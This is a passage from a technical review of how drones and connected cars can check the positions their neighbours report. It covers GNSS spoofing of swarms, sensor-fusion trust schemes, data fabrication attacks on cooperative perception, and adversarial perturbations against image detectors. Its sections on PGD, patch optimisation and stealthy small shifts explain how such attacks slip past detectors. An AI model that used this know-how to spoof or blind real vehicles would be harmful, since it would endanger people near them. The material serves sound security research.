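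An error in distance can become visible as the drones move. If the neighbour passes to one side, the line of sight turns and part of the error becomes a sideways one. This does not happen on a collision course, because two aircraft converging on the same point keep a constant bearing from each other, so each appears to stand still in the other's view (Martin, Riseley and Ford, 2021, *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*). The neighbour's apparent size eventually reveals the error. A drone reported at 15 metres should span 23 pixels, but it spans 35 if it is really 10 metres away. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the drones are then a third of a second from colliding.

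These hidden errors are often less dangerous than sideways ones. In a head-on encounter at that speed, a 5-metre error in distance changes the expected time of collision by only 0.17 seconds and does not affect which side to pass on. The same error matters more in a slow, dense group, because a robot moving at 4 metres per second takes over a second to cover 5 metres.

LiDAR measures distance well, but its main difficulty is hitting the drone at all. Beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart in both directions are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 35 centimetres apart at 100 metres. At that spacing, a solid drone body 35 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres tall would return an average of about one point per scan at 50 metres and one every three or four scans at 100 metres. Echoes too weak to register would lower these figures. Still, one genuine return is enough to expose a 5-metre error in distance,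 because the echo arrives 33 nanoseconds earlier or later than the reported position implies, a difference LiDAR can easily measure.

A LiDAR can also give positive evidence that a claimed position is empty. If a beam passes through that position and returns from a wall behind it, no solid object was in the beam's way. This is useful in a warehouse, but in open sky there is usually nothing behind the claimed position to reflect the beam.

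### How far away can a detector find a drone?

Published detection ranges vary widely, mostly because the targets differ. Using a camera on the ground, Martin and colleagues detected a light twin-engine aircraft coming in to land at an Australian airport at an average of 1,635 metres. After the flights, they set the detector's threshold to the lowest value that gave no false alarms on those recordings. Detection is also easier with a fixed camera than with one on a moving drone.

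Smyers and colleagues tested how well aircraft can be detected at different distances using AVOIDDS, their set of computer-generated images of full-size aircraft. Their main model detected 98.3 per cent of the aircraft within 150 metres, 96.0 per cent between 150 and 500 metres, and 81.8 per cent beyond that. It detected 98.8 per cent of Boeing 737s but only 84.4 per cent of Cessna Skyhawks, which have a wingspan of about 11 metres. A drone 0.35 metres wide looks as large at 16 metres as a Skyhawk does at 500, so these high figures can't be used as the probability of detecting a small drone 50 metres away.

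The researchers also trained a second model on a narrower set of pictures, all taken near Palo Alto in good weather and before mid-afternoon. When tested on the full range of conditions, it found 92.8 per cent of the aircraft, slightly more than the main model's 90.7 per cent. But 11.6 per cent of its boxes were wrong, compared with 0.3 per cent for the main model. In a visual check, wrong boxes raise P_F, which makes every hit weaker evidence for the reported position.

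Each of the 8,640 simulated encounters was set up to end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft reacted. With the main model, 14.3 per cent still ended that way, compared with 16.5 per cent with the second model. The main model detected the Boeing 737 best, but near mid-air collisions were more frequent with the 737 than with the smaller King Air.

ViSafe calculates its range from the image size its detector needs, which is about 14 pixels across the aircraft for a 95 per cent probability of tracking it. With ViSafe's cameras, the calculated range is 163.2 times the aircraft's frontal diagonal, or 287 metres for the large six-rotor drone in its tests and 525 metres for a fixed-wing one. A drone with a 0.35-metre diagonal would have to be within 57 metres. If drones A and B from the first example were that small and closed at 30 metres per second, A would have 1.9 seconds to check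 B's report and get out of the way. With the 1,000-pixel camera used above, B would not span 14 pixels until it was 25 metres away.

In real flights, ViSafe encountered other drones head-on, from the side, or while overtaking them. When the other drone was above the horizon, ViSafe kept a safe distance in all six comparable tests. When it was below the horizon, ViSafe failed in four out of six. In simulation, it failed in 10 per cent of 6,000 runs above the horizon and 91 per cent of 6,000 below it. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the detector, which loses track of a drone when the background changes quickly. The counts measure the whole system, including its manoeuvres, so they are not the detector's miss rates. But a visual check that used the same detection probability above and below the horizon would clearly make errors.

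The newest pictures, in the LRDDv3 dataset, are closer to this problem. Peterson and colleagues flew one small drone with a camera and another as its target on 17 days over eight months. They collected 102,532 pictures at distances of up to 200 metres, mostly under 50 metres, and in some the target covers only 12 pixels in total. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. A standard detector scored 0.543 when it shrank each picture to 640 pixels across and 0.822 at 1,920 pixels. The original 4K pictures are about 3,840 pixels across, so shrinking them to 640 makes a drone that was 7 pixels wide about one pixel wide. The scores combine all distances and do not give the probability of detecting a drone at any particular distance.

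*Best Engineering Practices for Automated Systems* (2025), a report for the FAA by the university group ASSURE, does break results down by distance. With a standard detector, accuracy fell quickly beyond 100 feet (30 metres). Cutting each picture into overlapping slices and searching them at full resolution kept accuracy above 60 per cent at 125 feet (38 metres) for small drones. But the detector then had to search more than 20 slices per picture, which took about 20 times as much computing. A drone with limited power may have to search fewer pictures per second, so it would take longer to collect the three or ten frames in the table above.

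### Blind directions, hidden drones and bad weather

ViSafe's equipment weighs 1.6 kilograms, but its six cameras cover only about a quarter of all directions (220 degrees horizontally and 48 degrees vertically). ASSURE recommends a view in every direction, including straight up and down, because in crowded airspace a drone may approach from anywhere. A receiver with less coverage can't check many of the reports it gets. It could turn to look, but on a small drone that may interrupt the flight or point the camera away from another hazard.

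A drone inside the camera's coverage may still be hidden behind a building, a tree or another drone. If the receiver has a map of fixed obstacles, it can tell when a claimed position is hidden and ignore the missing detection. Moving obstacles are harder to allow for. An attacker who can choose where to place a ghost would benefit from putting it behind an obstacle, where a missing detection looks normal.

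Bad weather lowers the detection probability, but the drop may be small until conditions are severe. ASSURE's researchers tested a detector on simulated city scenes and measured a mean average precision of 0.974 in clear air, 0.951 in light fog, 0.938 in moderate fog and 0.548 in heavy fog. Image noise can also impair detection. When they added random black and white specks to real pictures, even the lightest level cut the score from 0.961 to 0.394. In AVOIDDS, however, the main model's recall was lower in clear weather than under scattered or overcast cloud. Smyers and colleagues suggest that the landscape may hide an aircraft better in clear air or that pale clouds may increase contrast.

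ASSURE also examined two measures of picture quality that a drone might use to estimate how reliable its own detector is. Both tracked detection performance only roughly, and both gave better scores in light fog than in clear air. A visual check could not yet use either measure to set P_D with much confidence.

Finally, the receiver's own position may be wrong. If it is off by 10 metres, the receiver will look for every neighbour 10 metres away from the right place. With only one neighbour, it can't determine which of the two positions is false. With several, a common offset suggests that the receiver's own position is wrong, unless the neighbours all received the same counterfeit satellite signals and the receiver did not.

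### When every position is wrong by the same amount

If counterfeit signals shift the reported positions of the receiver and all its neighbours equally, the check cannot detect the shift, because it cancels when the receiver subtracts its own position from a neighbour's. Suppose a neighbour is 50 metres north of the receiver, and spoofing moves both reported positions 10 metres east. The receiver still expects to find the neighbour 50 metres north, and the camera detects it there. In the formula for the check, adding the same shift to p and q leaves p − q unchanged, so a better camera or detector would not help.

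A common shift requires GNSS spoofing that reaches both the reporting robot and the robot receiving its reports. An insider who lies about one robot's position can't cause it, and neither can an outsider who forges that robot's messages. The robots still keep the right distance from each other, but the whole group can drift into a building or out of its permitted area. Traffic outside the group is also a hazard if its reported positions are correct.

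*Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) describes this blind spot for swarms that compare reported positions with measured distances between drones. It proves that a detector using only relative quantities gives the same output whether or not the same shift is added to every reported position. The proof applies an older result about locating networks. The paper's measurements use radio, but the argument applies equally to cameras.

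Park and Yoo then simulated a shift that grew by 2 to 20 centimetres per second. Two existing kinds of relative detector scored between 0.48 and 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A fuller version of one of them flagged only one attack in 60, below its false-alarm rate in normal flight. Real spoofing would not shift every drone by exactly the same amount, so they added imperfections based on measurements from another team's spoofing hardware. A distance check still flagged only 7 per cent of runs. However, a single transmitter can preserve the formation exactly for at most nine receivers. A larger swarm would require several coordinated transmitters, which Park and Yoo assume the attacker has in their tests with up to 128 drones.

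Park and Yoo's remedy is to give some drones an anchor, a way of finding their absolute position without GNSS. An anchor might be a camera pointing down at landmarks whose positions are known, or a set of fixed radio beacons. So a camera can help against a common shift after all, provided it observes the ground and not just the neighbours. One trusted anchor is enough to reveal a common shift. To recover everyone's true position, the method works in three steps:

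1. It uses the measured distances between drones to reconstruct the shape of the swarm. The shape could still be anywhere, at any angle, or a mirror image.
2. It moves, turns and if necessary flips the shape to fit the anchors' positions. This takes at least three anchors that are not in a straight line. The program tries every set of three and keeps the fit that agrees with the most anchors, so that a few false ones do little harm.
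3. It reads off the position of every drone, including those without an anchor.

In 20 simulated flights of eight drones, four of which had anchors, spoofing moved the swarm by about 10.1 metres. The method located the drones without anchors with a median error of 0.39 metres. In five further runs that used computer-generated camera images as the anchors, the error was 0.07 metres, compared with a drift of 3.2 metres. Park and Yoo used no real aircraft or radio signals.

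The anchors have to be trustworthy. The median error stayed at 0.31 metres with a quarter of them compromised, but rose to 2.27 metres with half compromised. To withstand f false anchors, the swarm needs at least 2f + 1 or f + 3 anchors, whichever is larger. The camera anchors also lost accuracy quickly once a drone drifted more than about 4 metres, because the landmarks began to leave the field of view.

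A slow enough attack can be mistaken for an anchor's own drift. In simulations, the slowest shift that a simple detector could reliably catch was about 2.66γ + 1.3 centimetres per second, where γ is the rate at which the anchor's estimate can drift, in centimetres per second. For an anchor that drifts by 1 centimetre per second, that is about 4 centimetres per second, and a shift just below that rate would carry the swarm about 2.4 metres off course in a minute. A more elaborate method looks for a change in the drift rate and can detect slower attacks, but it needs about ten seconds of data from before the attack began.

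## What happened when such checks were built and tested?

Cars that broadcast their positions raise the same problem as drones, and engineers had a visual check running in a car by 2014. Connected cars send Cooperative Awareness Messages, which contain the time and the sender's position, heading and speed. In *Multi-sensor data fusion for checking plausibility of V2V communications*, Obst, Hobert and Reisdorf (2014) compared these messages with the vehicles that a Mobileye camera tracked from the receiving car. Their system estimates the probability that each sender exists, which should be low for a car that doesn't exist because the camera never finds it. They tried a prototype on several drives in city traffic. However, in *Design, Implementation and Testing of a Real Time System*, Fontanesi, Fanucci and Hofmann (2016) point out that the published results cover only one scenario. The results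 show that the comparison can run in a real car, but not how often it would catch a false report or reject a true one.

Fontanesi and colleagues worked on an earlier step, matching each message to the vehicle in the picture that sent it. They drove a Volkswagen with a camera and a radio behind an Audi with a radio but no camera. GPS gave a new position about once a second, so they needed a Kalman filter to estimate the positions in between. The camera data received a time stamp when it reached the car's internal network, which was after the camera took the picture, and a fixed correction removed only part of this error.

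The matching succeeded when the researchers compared the paths of the two tracks and ignored timing. This comparison would not expose a report that puts a car 5 metres ahead of its true position on the same road. The Audi also sent no false reports, so the test did not show whether the matching could catch one.

### Arranging for robots to observe each other

A robot can't check a neighbour that is out of view. In a warehouse where one computer plans all the routes, it can make robots pass within view of each other at set times. This co-observation planning is meant to guard against a compromised robot that enters a forbidden area, perhaps one where a person is working, while reporting that it is still on its route.

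In *HOLA ROBOTS* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023), every robot reports its own position and the robots it observes. The central computer predicts from the plan which sightings should occur. It raises an alarm if an expected sighting doesn't happen or an unexpected one does.

An attacker who knows everyone's routes can still enter the forbidden area between sightings, so the computer also limits how many future steps it announces. Before each announcement, a program treats each robot in turn as the possible attacker and checks whether the unannounced part of the plan could bring a witness into view of any detour through the forbidden area. If not, the computer announces fewer steps. Wardega and colleagues prove that a stealthy attacker, meaning one that leaves its route only when it is certain to go unnoticed, will then never leave it. The proof also covers several compromised robots,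 as long as they don't know about each other and can't coordinate. It gives no guarantee against an attacker willing to risk being noticed.

The researchers tested such bold attackers in simulation, on grids of 32 by 32 squares with about 200 obstacles. With 100 robots, the computer missed 22 per cent of the intrusions when it used sightings, compared with nearly all of them when it relied on the robots' reports about themselves. It missed more when there were fewer robots, because they met less often. With sightings, it missed 16 per cent of intrusions when it announced one step at a time and about 64 per cent when it announced more than 25. Without sightings, it missed 80 per cent even when it announced one step at a time.

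In these simulations, a robot always detects a neighbour in an adjacent square. Real detectors sometimes miss, and under this check a single miss raises an alarm. If a robot detects its neighbour at 99 per cent of their meetings and misses are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a mission with 100 meetings is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A practical version would have to weigh several frames from each meeting, as in the belief update described earlier.

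Yang and Tron (2024), in *Enhancing Security in Multi-Robot Systems through Co-Observation Planning*, extend the method from grids to continuous space. Suppose a robot has sightings at positions q₁ and q₂, at times t₁ and t₂, and its top speed is v. It can visit a point q in between and still arrive on time only if

|q₁ − q| + |q − q₂| ≤ v(t₂ − t₁).

These points fill an ellipse with the two sightings at its foci. If no forbidden area overlaps the ellipse, the robot can't enter one without missing its next sighting. For example, if the sightings are 8 metres and 10 seconds apart and the top speed is 1 metre per second, the robot can stray at most 3 metres from the straight line between them. With 20 seconds between sightings, it can stray up to 9.2 metres.

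A robot can therefore be several metres from its reported position and still appear at every scheduled sighting. That may be acceptable for protecting a fixed area, because the planner can keep the ellipse away from it. Scheduled sightings are less useful for protecting a neighbouring robot on the next route. Raven's attacks used position errors within normal GNSS error and needed only a few messages, so sightings would have to be almost continuous to catch them.

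The schedule also restricts what the robots can do. In a simulated task, three robots had to map a 10-metre square with two forbidden zones. The planner found no secure solution until Yang and Tron added a fixed checkpoint, such as a security camera, and even then the robots left one corner unexplored. Adding three robots that moved between the original routes as witnesses allowed much better coverage, but adding two was not enough. The guarantee covers only one compromised robot and depends on robots observing each other whenever they come close enough.

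### Weighing observers by trust

MATE, the multi-agent trust estimator, can work without a receiver whose own sensor is trusted. Hallyburton and Pajic designed it for road junctions where cars and fixed LiDAR units observe the same traffic (*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, 2025). Each observer sends a central computer its own position, the objects it tracks and an outline of its field of view. The computer must be trustworthy, but any observer may be an insider.

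An observer should lose trust for missing an object only if the object was within its view. MATE computes the outline of that view by ray tracing. It flattens the LiDAR point cloud onto a map of the ground and takes the farthest return in each direction as the limit of the view. The outline changes from moment to moment and excludes the space behind a parked van. Earlier systems often used a fixed circle, which would penalise an honest observer for failing to detect a car behind the van.

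MATE then keeps a trust estimate for every observer and every tracked object. Each estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose parameters, α and β, are running totals of the evidence for and against. Its average is α/(α + β). A piece of evidence with value v and confidence c, where v is between 0 and 1, adds cv to α and c(1 − v) to β. For an object, v is 1 if an observer tracks it and 0 if the observer should track it but does not, and c is MATE's trust in that observer.

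Suppose one observer reports a car that three others, all with a clear view of the spot, do not detect. Each observer has a trust of 0.8, and the reported car starts with α = β = 1, or a trust of 0.5. One frame adds 0.8 to α and 2.4 to β, and the car's trust falls to 0.35. After ten frames it is 0.26. The observer that reported the car then loses trust because it tracked a doubtful object, and its later reports count for less. MATE can also give negative evidence extra weight, so an observer loses trust faster than it gains it.

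Finally, the computer uses a Kalman filter to combine the observers' data and scales each observer's influence by its trust. In the simplest setting, an observer with a trust of 0.2 moves the shared estimate one-fifth as far as it otherwise would. The computer flags objects with low trust but continues to track them in case the evidence changes.

Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE in CARLA, a driving simulator, with four observers in each scene. When one observer reported objects that did not exist, MATE removed 94 per cent of the extra error that the attack caused. When two observers were malicious, it removed 76 per cent. The error measure combines mistakes in position with a penalty for having too many or too few objects. In a third case, an observer hid two real objects. The shared picture hardly changed, because the other observers still tracked them, but MATE correctly lowered its trust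 in that observer.

The researchers also report that MATE identifies compromised observers with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. The underlying score, 87 per cent in the first case, measures how close the trust estimates are to 1 for honest observers and to 0 for compromised ones, not the share of observers that MATE labels correctly.

The larger problem for checking peer-reported positions is that MATE's attackers lie about what they observe, not about where they are. Hallyburton and Pajic list false own positions as a possible threat, but their tests assume that observers report their positions and field-of-view outlines truthfully. They expect a false outline to cause disagreements that MATE would detect, but leave that for later work. They also warn that colluding observers could support each other's reports of nonexistent objects, and that a single observer provides no basis for judging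 an object, as would be the case for two drones with no others nearby.

### Fabricated LiDAR data

In some collaborative perception systems, cars share more than lists of objects. They exchange LiDAR point clouds or feature maps, the grids of numbers that a detection network computes from a point cloud before it marks any objects. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied an insider who alters this data to add a car that isn't there or hide one that is. Their attacks on such systems succeeded in 86 to 99 per cent of simulated scenarios. The researchers also used recordings from three real cars at Mcity, a mock city for vehicle tests. In one scenario, the driving software Baidu Apollo stopped for a car that wasn't there.

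Their defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), has each car draw a map of the road from its LiDAR and mark every region as free, occupied or unknown. The cars exchange these maps. CAD raises an alarm if the combined data contains a car in a region that an honest vehicle has marked as free, or no object in a region marked as occupied. The researchers allowed the attacker to know about the defence and to send a false map that agreed with the false data.

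According to the paper's abstract, CAD detected 91.5 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. The detailed results are somewhat lower, at 81 to 84 per cent for the individual attacks. The results using only the receiving car's own map are more relevant to a drone that has to check reports alone. With that map, CAD detected 70 to 78 per cent of non-existent objects but only 24 to 29 per cent of hidden ones. When the cars shared their maps, it detected 80 to 85 per cent of non-existent objects. These percentages also count the detector's ordinary mistakes.

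A LiDAR check can therefore catch most ghosts, at least on a road. But CAD relies on conditions that a drone would lack. It marks a region as free when the laser reflects off the ground there, and open sky reflects nothing back. It assumes cars know their own positions to within about 10 centimetres, while a drone's ordinary GNSS error is measured in metres. It also works best with large objects, and its false-alarm rate rose by about 12 percentage points when the ghosts were pedestrians instead of cars.

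CAD keeps the receiving car's own map unless another system has found that the car's sensors are compromised. Zhang and colleagues exclude GPS spoofing and laser attacks on the LiDAR from their threat model, so their results depend on the receiving car having uncompromised sensors and an accurate position.

### Small shifts get through

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes PosePert, a newer attack that slightly changes where real cars appear to be instead of inventing or hiding cars. An insider alters its feature map so that the victim's system places a neighbouring car to one side, by at most half a metre per frame in the paper's driving scenarios. Moving a 4-metre car half a metre sideways covers only 2 square metres of new road, and CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres.

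A shift of half a metre can still cause trouble, because the victim's software predicts the other car's path from its successive positions. A few consistent shifts can look like the start of a lane change. In the CARLA simulator, the attack made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs. In ten other runs, a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane, and the attack delayed the victim's braking in four of them.

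The researchers tested existing defences with thresholds that allowed false alarms in 5 per cent of clean cases. LUCIA and MADE look for unusual feature maps, and PoseGuard is the researchers' own defence. On simulated data, the defences caught the following shares of attacks:

| Defence | Single shifts of 0.5 to 2 m | Repeated shifts of up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% |
| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–8% |
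| MADE | 7–9% | 5–8% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% |

Random guessing would catch 5 per cent at this setting. MATE caught no more than that, even with the larger shifts, and ROBOSAC did no better. ROBOSAC compares the results from random groups of teammates with the receiver's own perception, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026). Hallyburton and Pajic count shifted objects among the threats MATE should handle, but their three case studies contained only invented and hidden objects.

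PoseGuard does better because it focuses on the objects that matter for the next manoeuvre. If the combined data conflict with the car's own sensor readings about such an object, it compares each vehicle's data for that small region. An attacker usually has to amplify the false data to outweigh the honest vehicles' data, and the amplification is visible at close range. But on recordings from real cars, PoseGuard caught only about half of the repeated small shifts.

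An attacker can also leave out the amplification, which lowers the success rate but makes the attack harder to detect. PoseGuard, the best of these defences, then caught only 9 to 15 per cent of attacks, while 42 to 68 per cent of attacks still moved the detected car close to the intended place.

PosePert would not work the same way against a visual check in which the drone keeps its own observation separate from the neighbour's message. The attack succeeds because the victim mixes the insider's data with its own before detecting any objects. Zhang, Zhang and Mao mention a similar remedy for cars, ignoring outside data wherever a car's own sensors are good enough, but add that nobody has found a reliable way to do this without losing sight of hidden objects. The reason CAD fails does apply to drones, however, because a false report can stay within the ordinary GNSS error that the gate has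 to allow.

### The cost of rejecting honest reports

A check that discounts partners' data too readily can do more harm than the attack. *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes tests of two filters that reduce the influence of untrusted partners. With no threat present, the filters lowered detection accuracy by 13 to 21 points, mostly because they suppressed useful data from honest vehicles. Corrupting one partner's data lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, because data from the other vehicles outweighed it. That corruption was not designed to fool the detector, and a better attack might have done more damage.

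The same tests compared two ways of scoring trust, one using roadside sensors as the reference and the other using the receiving car's own view. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the roadside method scored 0.785 at separating good partners from bad ones. The method using the car's own view scored 0.685, which fell to 0.651 when the car's estimate of its own position became less accurate. A drone has no roadside sensors to use as a reference, so its check would be vulnerable to the same drop.

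False objects can also appear without an attack. In simulations from *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), combining radio reports with a car's own sensor data created four false objects on average in one setting. A plausible cause is that small differences in position make one car look like two. A visual check would have to distinguish these objects from those created by an attacker.

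### Attacks on the sensor and the message together

None of these experiments combined a false position report with an attack on the sensor that was supposed to check it. The attackers were often powerful in other ways. In *CP-uniGuard* (2025), for example, the attacker knows the entire perception model and controls several vehicles, but changes only the data those vehicles send. MATE comes closest to testing a deceived sensor, because its false detections could equally come from an insider or from a physical attack on one observer's LiDAR. But its reported positions are not falsified, and the other observers can contradict the compromised one.

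PosePert demonstrates part of what Yeke and colleagues proposed, since it uses an adversarial perturbation to get false information past consistency checks. But the perturbation is in a shared feature map with about 140,000 cells. A peer-reported position is only a few numbers, which a drone compares with its detector's output after the detector has run, so an attacker who wants to disturb the detector has to change what the camera or LiDAR records.

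None of the results above comes from a drone in flight, either. ViSafe comes closest, but its developers left its ADS-B receiver out of their tests. The rates for cars are therefore a poor guide to how often a drone would detect a neighbour's false position report, even if nobody interfered with its camera.

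## How does small noise in an image mislead a classifier or detector?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within a fixed limit, that makes a trained model's answer as wrong as possible. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer for a picture gets further from the correct one. To find a perturbation, an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

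### Following the gradient

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S.

Here x is the picture, y the correct answer, θ the model's weights, L the loss and δ the change to the picture. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Most commonly, S allows no pixel to change by more than ε. On a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, researchers often set ε to 8/255, or about 0.03, a change that is hard to notice.

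No computer can try every possible δ, but it can calculate the gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses the gradient once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The method brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever would raise the loss.

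The gradient is accurate only close to the starting picture. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

The step size is α. The projection, Π, moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture and found that the final losses were all similar. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients would seldom find a perturbation that raises the loss much further. They didn't prove this, but researchers still commonly use PGD to test models.

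### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose the model classifies a picture as a drone whenever the score is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.03. If the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each change lowers the score by 0.0003. Together they lower it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. A picture that scored 2 now scores −1, so the model no longer classifies it as a drone.

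Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The net change is typically √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03, and the score stays close to 2. The aligned noise changes the score 100 times as much. That ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 1,000 for a picture with a million pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like linear models. They first tried the fast gradient sign method on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. A change of 0.25 per pixel, which is large but leaves the digits readable, raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. With GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, a change of only 0.007 per pixel altered the answer in their demonstration.

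The gap between aligned and random noise is just as clear in detectors. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) trained the detector YOLOv3 to find military and civilian vehicles in infrared video. They then calculated a single pattern, limited to 8/255, from vehicles 1,500 metres away and added it to every frame. They tested it at seven other distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres. The detector's mean average precision fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same size left it at 0.55, and the attack pattern with its pixels shuffled lowered it only to 0.46. The random specks in ASSURE's tests did far more damage than this random noise, but each speck turned a pixel completely black or white.

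### What researchers still dispute

The linear explanation has not held up well. Many deep networks compute a function made of linear pieces. If the explanation were right, a picture and its altered version should lie on the same piece, or on pieces with similar slopes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which the path from the original picture to the altered one crossed many pieces, usually more than a path of the same length in a random direction. Along the way, the gradient differed from its starting value by more than 250 per cent on average. The fast gradient sign method evidently works even where the linear approximation behind it is poor.

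Another explanation puts the cause in the data. Pictures contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the correct class, and ordinary training rewards a model for using them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call these patterns non-robust features because a small change can reverse them. The researchers altered photographs slightly so that a classifier gave a wrong answer, then relabelled each photograph with that answer. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new model trained only on these photographs classified ordinary ones well, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes.

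In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that small noise can mislead a network because of superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Small disturbances to many overlapping features can then add up to a large error in one of them. In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap made the model easier to attack and that training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of such training, and they could measure overlap only indirectly.

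The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) created artificial data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Models trained against attacks stopped representing the 70 weak features, and only those, so fewer features were left to overlap. But these were toy models that reconstruct their input, and Elimadi describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open question.

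For a moving camera, it matters more whether a perturbation still works when the picture changes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perturbations that use real features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained model. The researchers flipped, cropped and slightly rotated attacked pictures and varied the colours. Ordinary PGD attacks still produced the attacker's chosen answer 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers deliberately made perturbations that would not work on other models, only 4 per cent survived, and the classifier returned to the correct answer in 86 per cent of cases. So motion alone may remove some perturbations, but we can't expect an attacker to choose those.

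### From a wrong class to a wrong box

Because a detector returns boxes and not just a class, an attack can produce several kinds of error:

- It can delete a box by lowering its confidence below the threshold. A faint drone with a confidence of 0.55 is likely to need less of a push than a clear one with 0.95.
- It can change the class. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch changed YOLO's top answer from "bicycle", with a confidence of 0.95, to "motorbike", with 0.36.
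- It can shift or resize a box.
- It can create boxes where there is no object.
- It can create so many boxes that the system slows down. Many detectors compare overlapping boxes in pairs to remove duplicates, so ten times as many boxes can require up to a hundred times as many comparisons.

Some newer detectors do not need that last step, which removes one source of delay. In detectors that still use it, even a short delay matters when a drone has only a second or two to avoid another drone.

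Resizing a box can cause a large error in distance. Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, estimate the distance to an object of known size as f·W/w, where f and W are the focal length and true width, as before, and w is the width of the box. If an attack changes the box's width by δw, the estimate becomes

f·W/(w + δw).

In the earlier example, the detector should draw a box 7 pixels wide around a drone 50 metres away. If the attack narrows the box to 6 pixels, the estimated distance rises to 58 metres. Moving the 7-pixel box one pixel sideways would shift the drone's estimated position by only 5 centimetres.

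At close range, the attacker has to alter the box much more. If a drone reported at 15 metres is really 10 metres away, the attacker must narrow the drone's box by a third to hide the same 5-metre error as before.

### Noise in the data and patterns in the scene

Van Lier and colleagues added their pattern directly to the image data. An attacker doing this to a drone in flight would need access to its camera or to the data passing from the camera to the detector. They mention tampering during maintenance, a compromised software update and a supply-chain weakness as possible ways to gain access. The attackers that Yeke and colleagues consider can falsify a neighbour's position but do not have this access. An attacker who did could replace the whole image instead of adding small noise.

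An attacker can instead put a pattern in the scene, perhaps as a sticker or a printed patch, and let the camera photograph it. This changes S, the set of allowed changes, because the attacker can now alter colours as much as the ink allows, but only within a small area. Such a patch is usually easy for a person to notice, so "small adversarial noise" is a poor description of it.

The attacker also loses control over how the pattern looks in the picture, because that depends on distance, angle, light and blur. Chen and Chu (2024) point out in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* that researchers can assume ideal conditions in digital experiments, while physical experiments are subject to changing light and cloud.

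To cope with these changes, an attacker can search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. The problem becomes

maximise the average, over random views t, of L(θ, t(x, p), y),

where p is the pattern and t(x, p) is the picture x with the pattern in it, after a random change such as a rotation or a different brightness. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. A pattern that works from only one angle gets a low average, so the search favours patterns that work from many.

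Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, varied the angle by up to 20 degrees and the brightness by up to 10 per cent. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. A patch might fail outside the range of views covered by the search, for example when a drone banks by 40 degrees.

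### Attacking a model without having it

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient. An attack that uses the weights is called a white-box attack, and it is realistic if the drone uses a public model without further training or if the attacker steals the software. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit many pictures to the model and study its scores, as in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*. This isn't normally possible with a drone in flight. The attacker can instead calculate a perturbation on a substitute model and rely on transfer, the tendency of a perturbation made for one model to mislead another.

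Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. They attributed this to models learning similar weights for the same task. Ilyas and colleagues argue that an image altered to fool one model can also fool another because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Under either explanation, this transfer should be weaker when the models or their data differ more.

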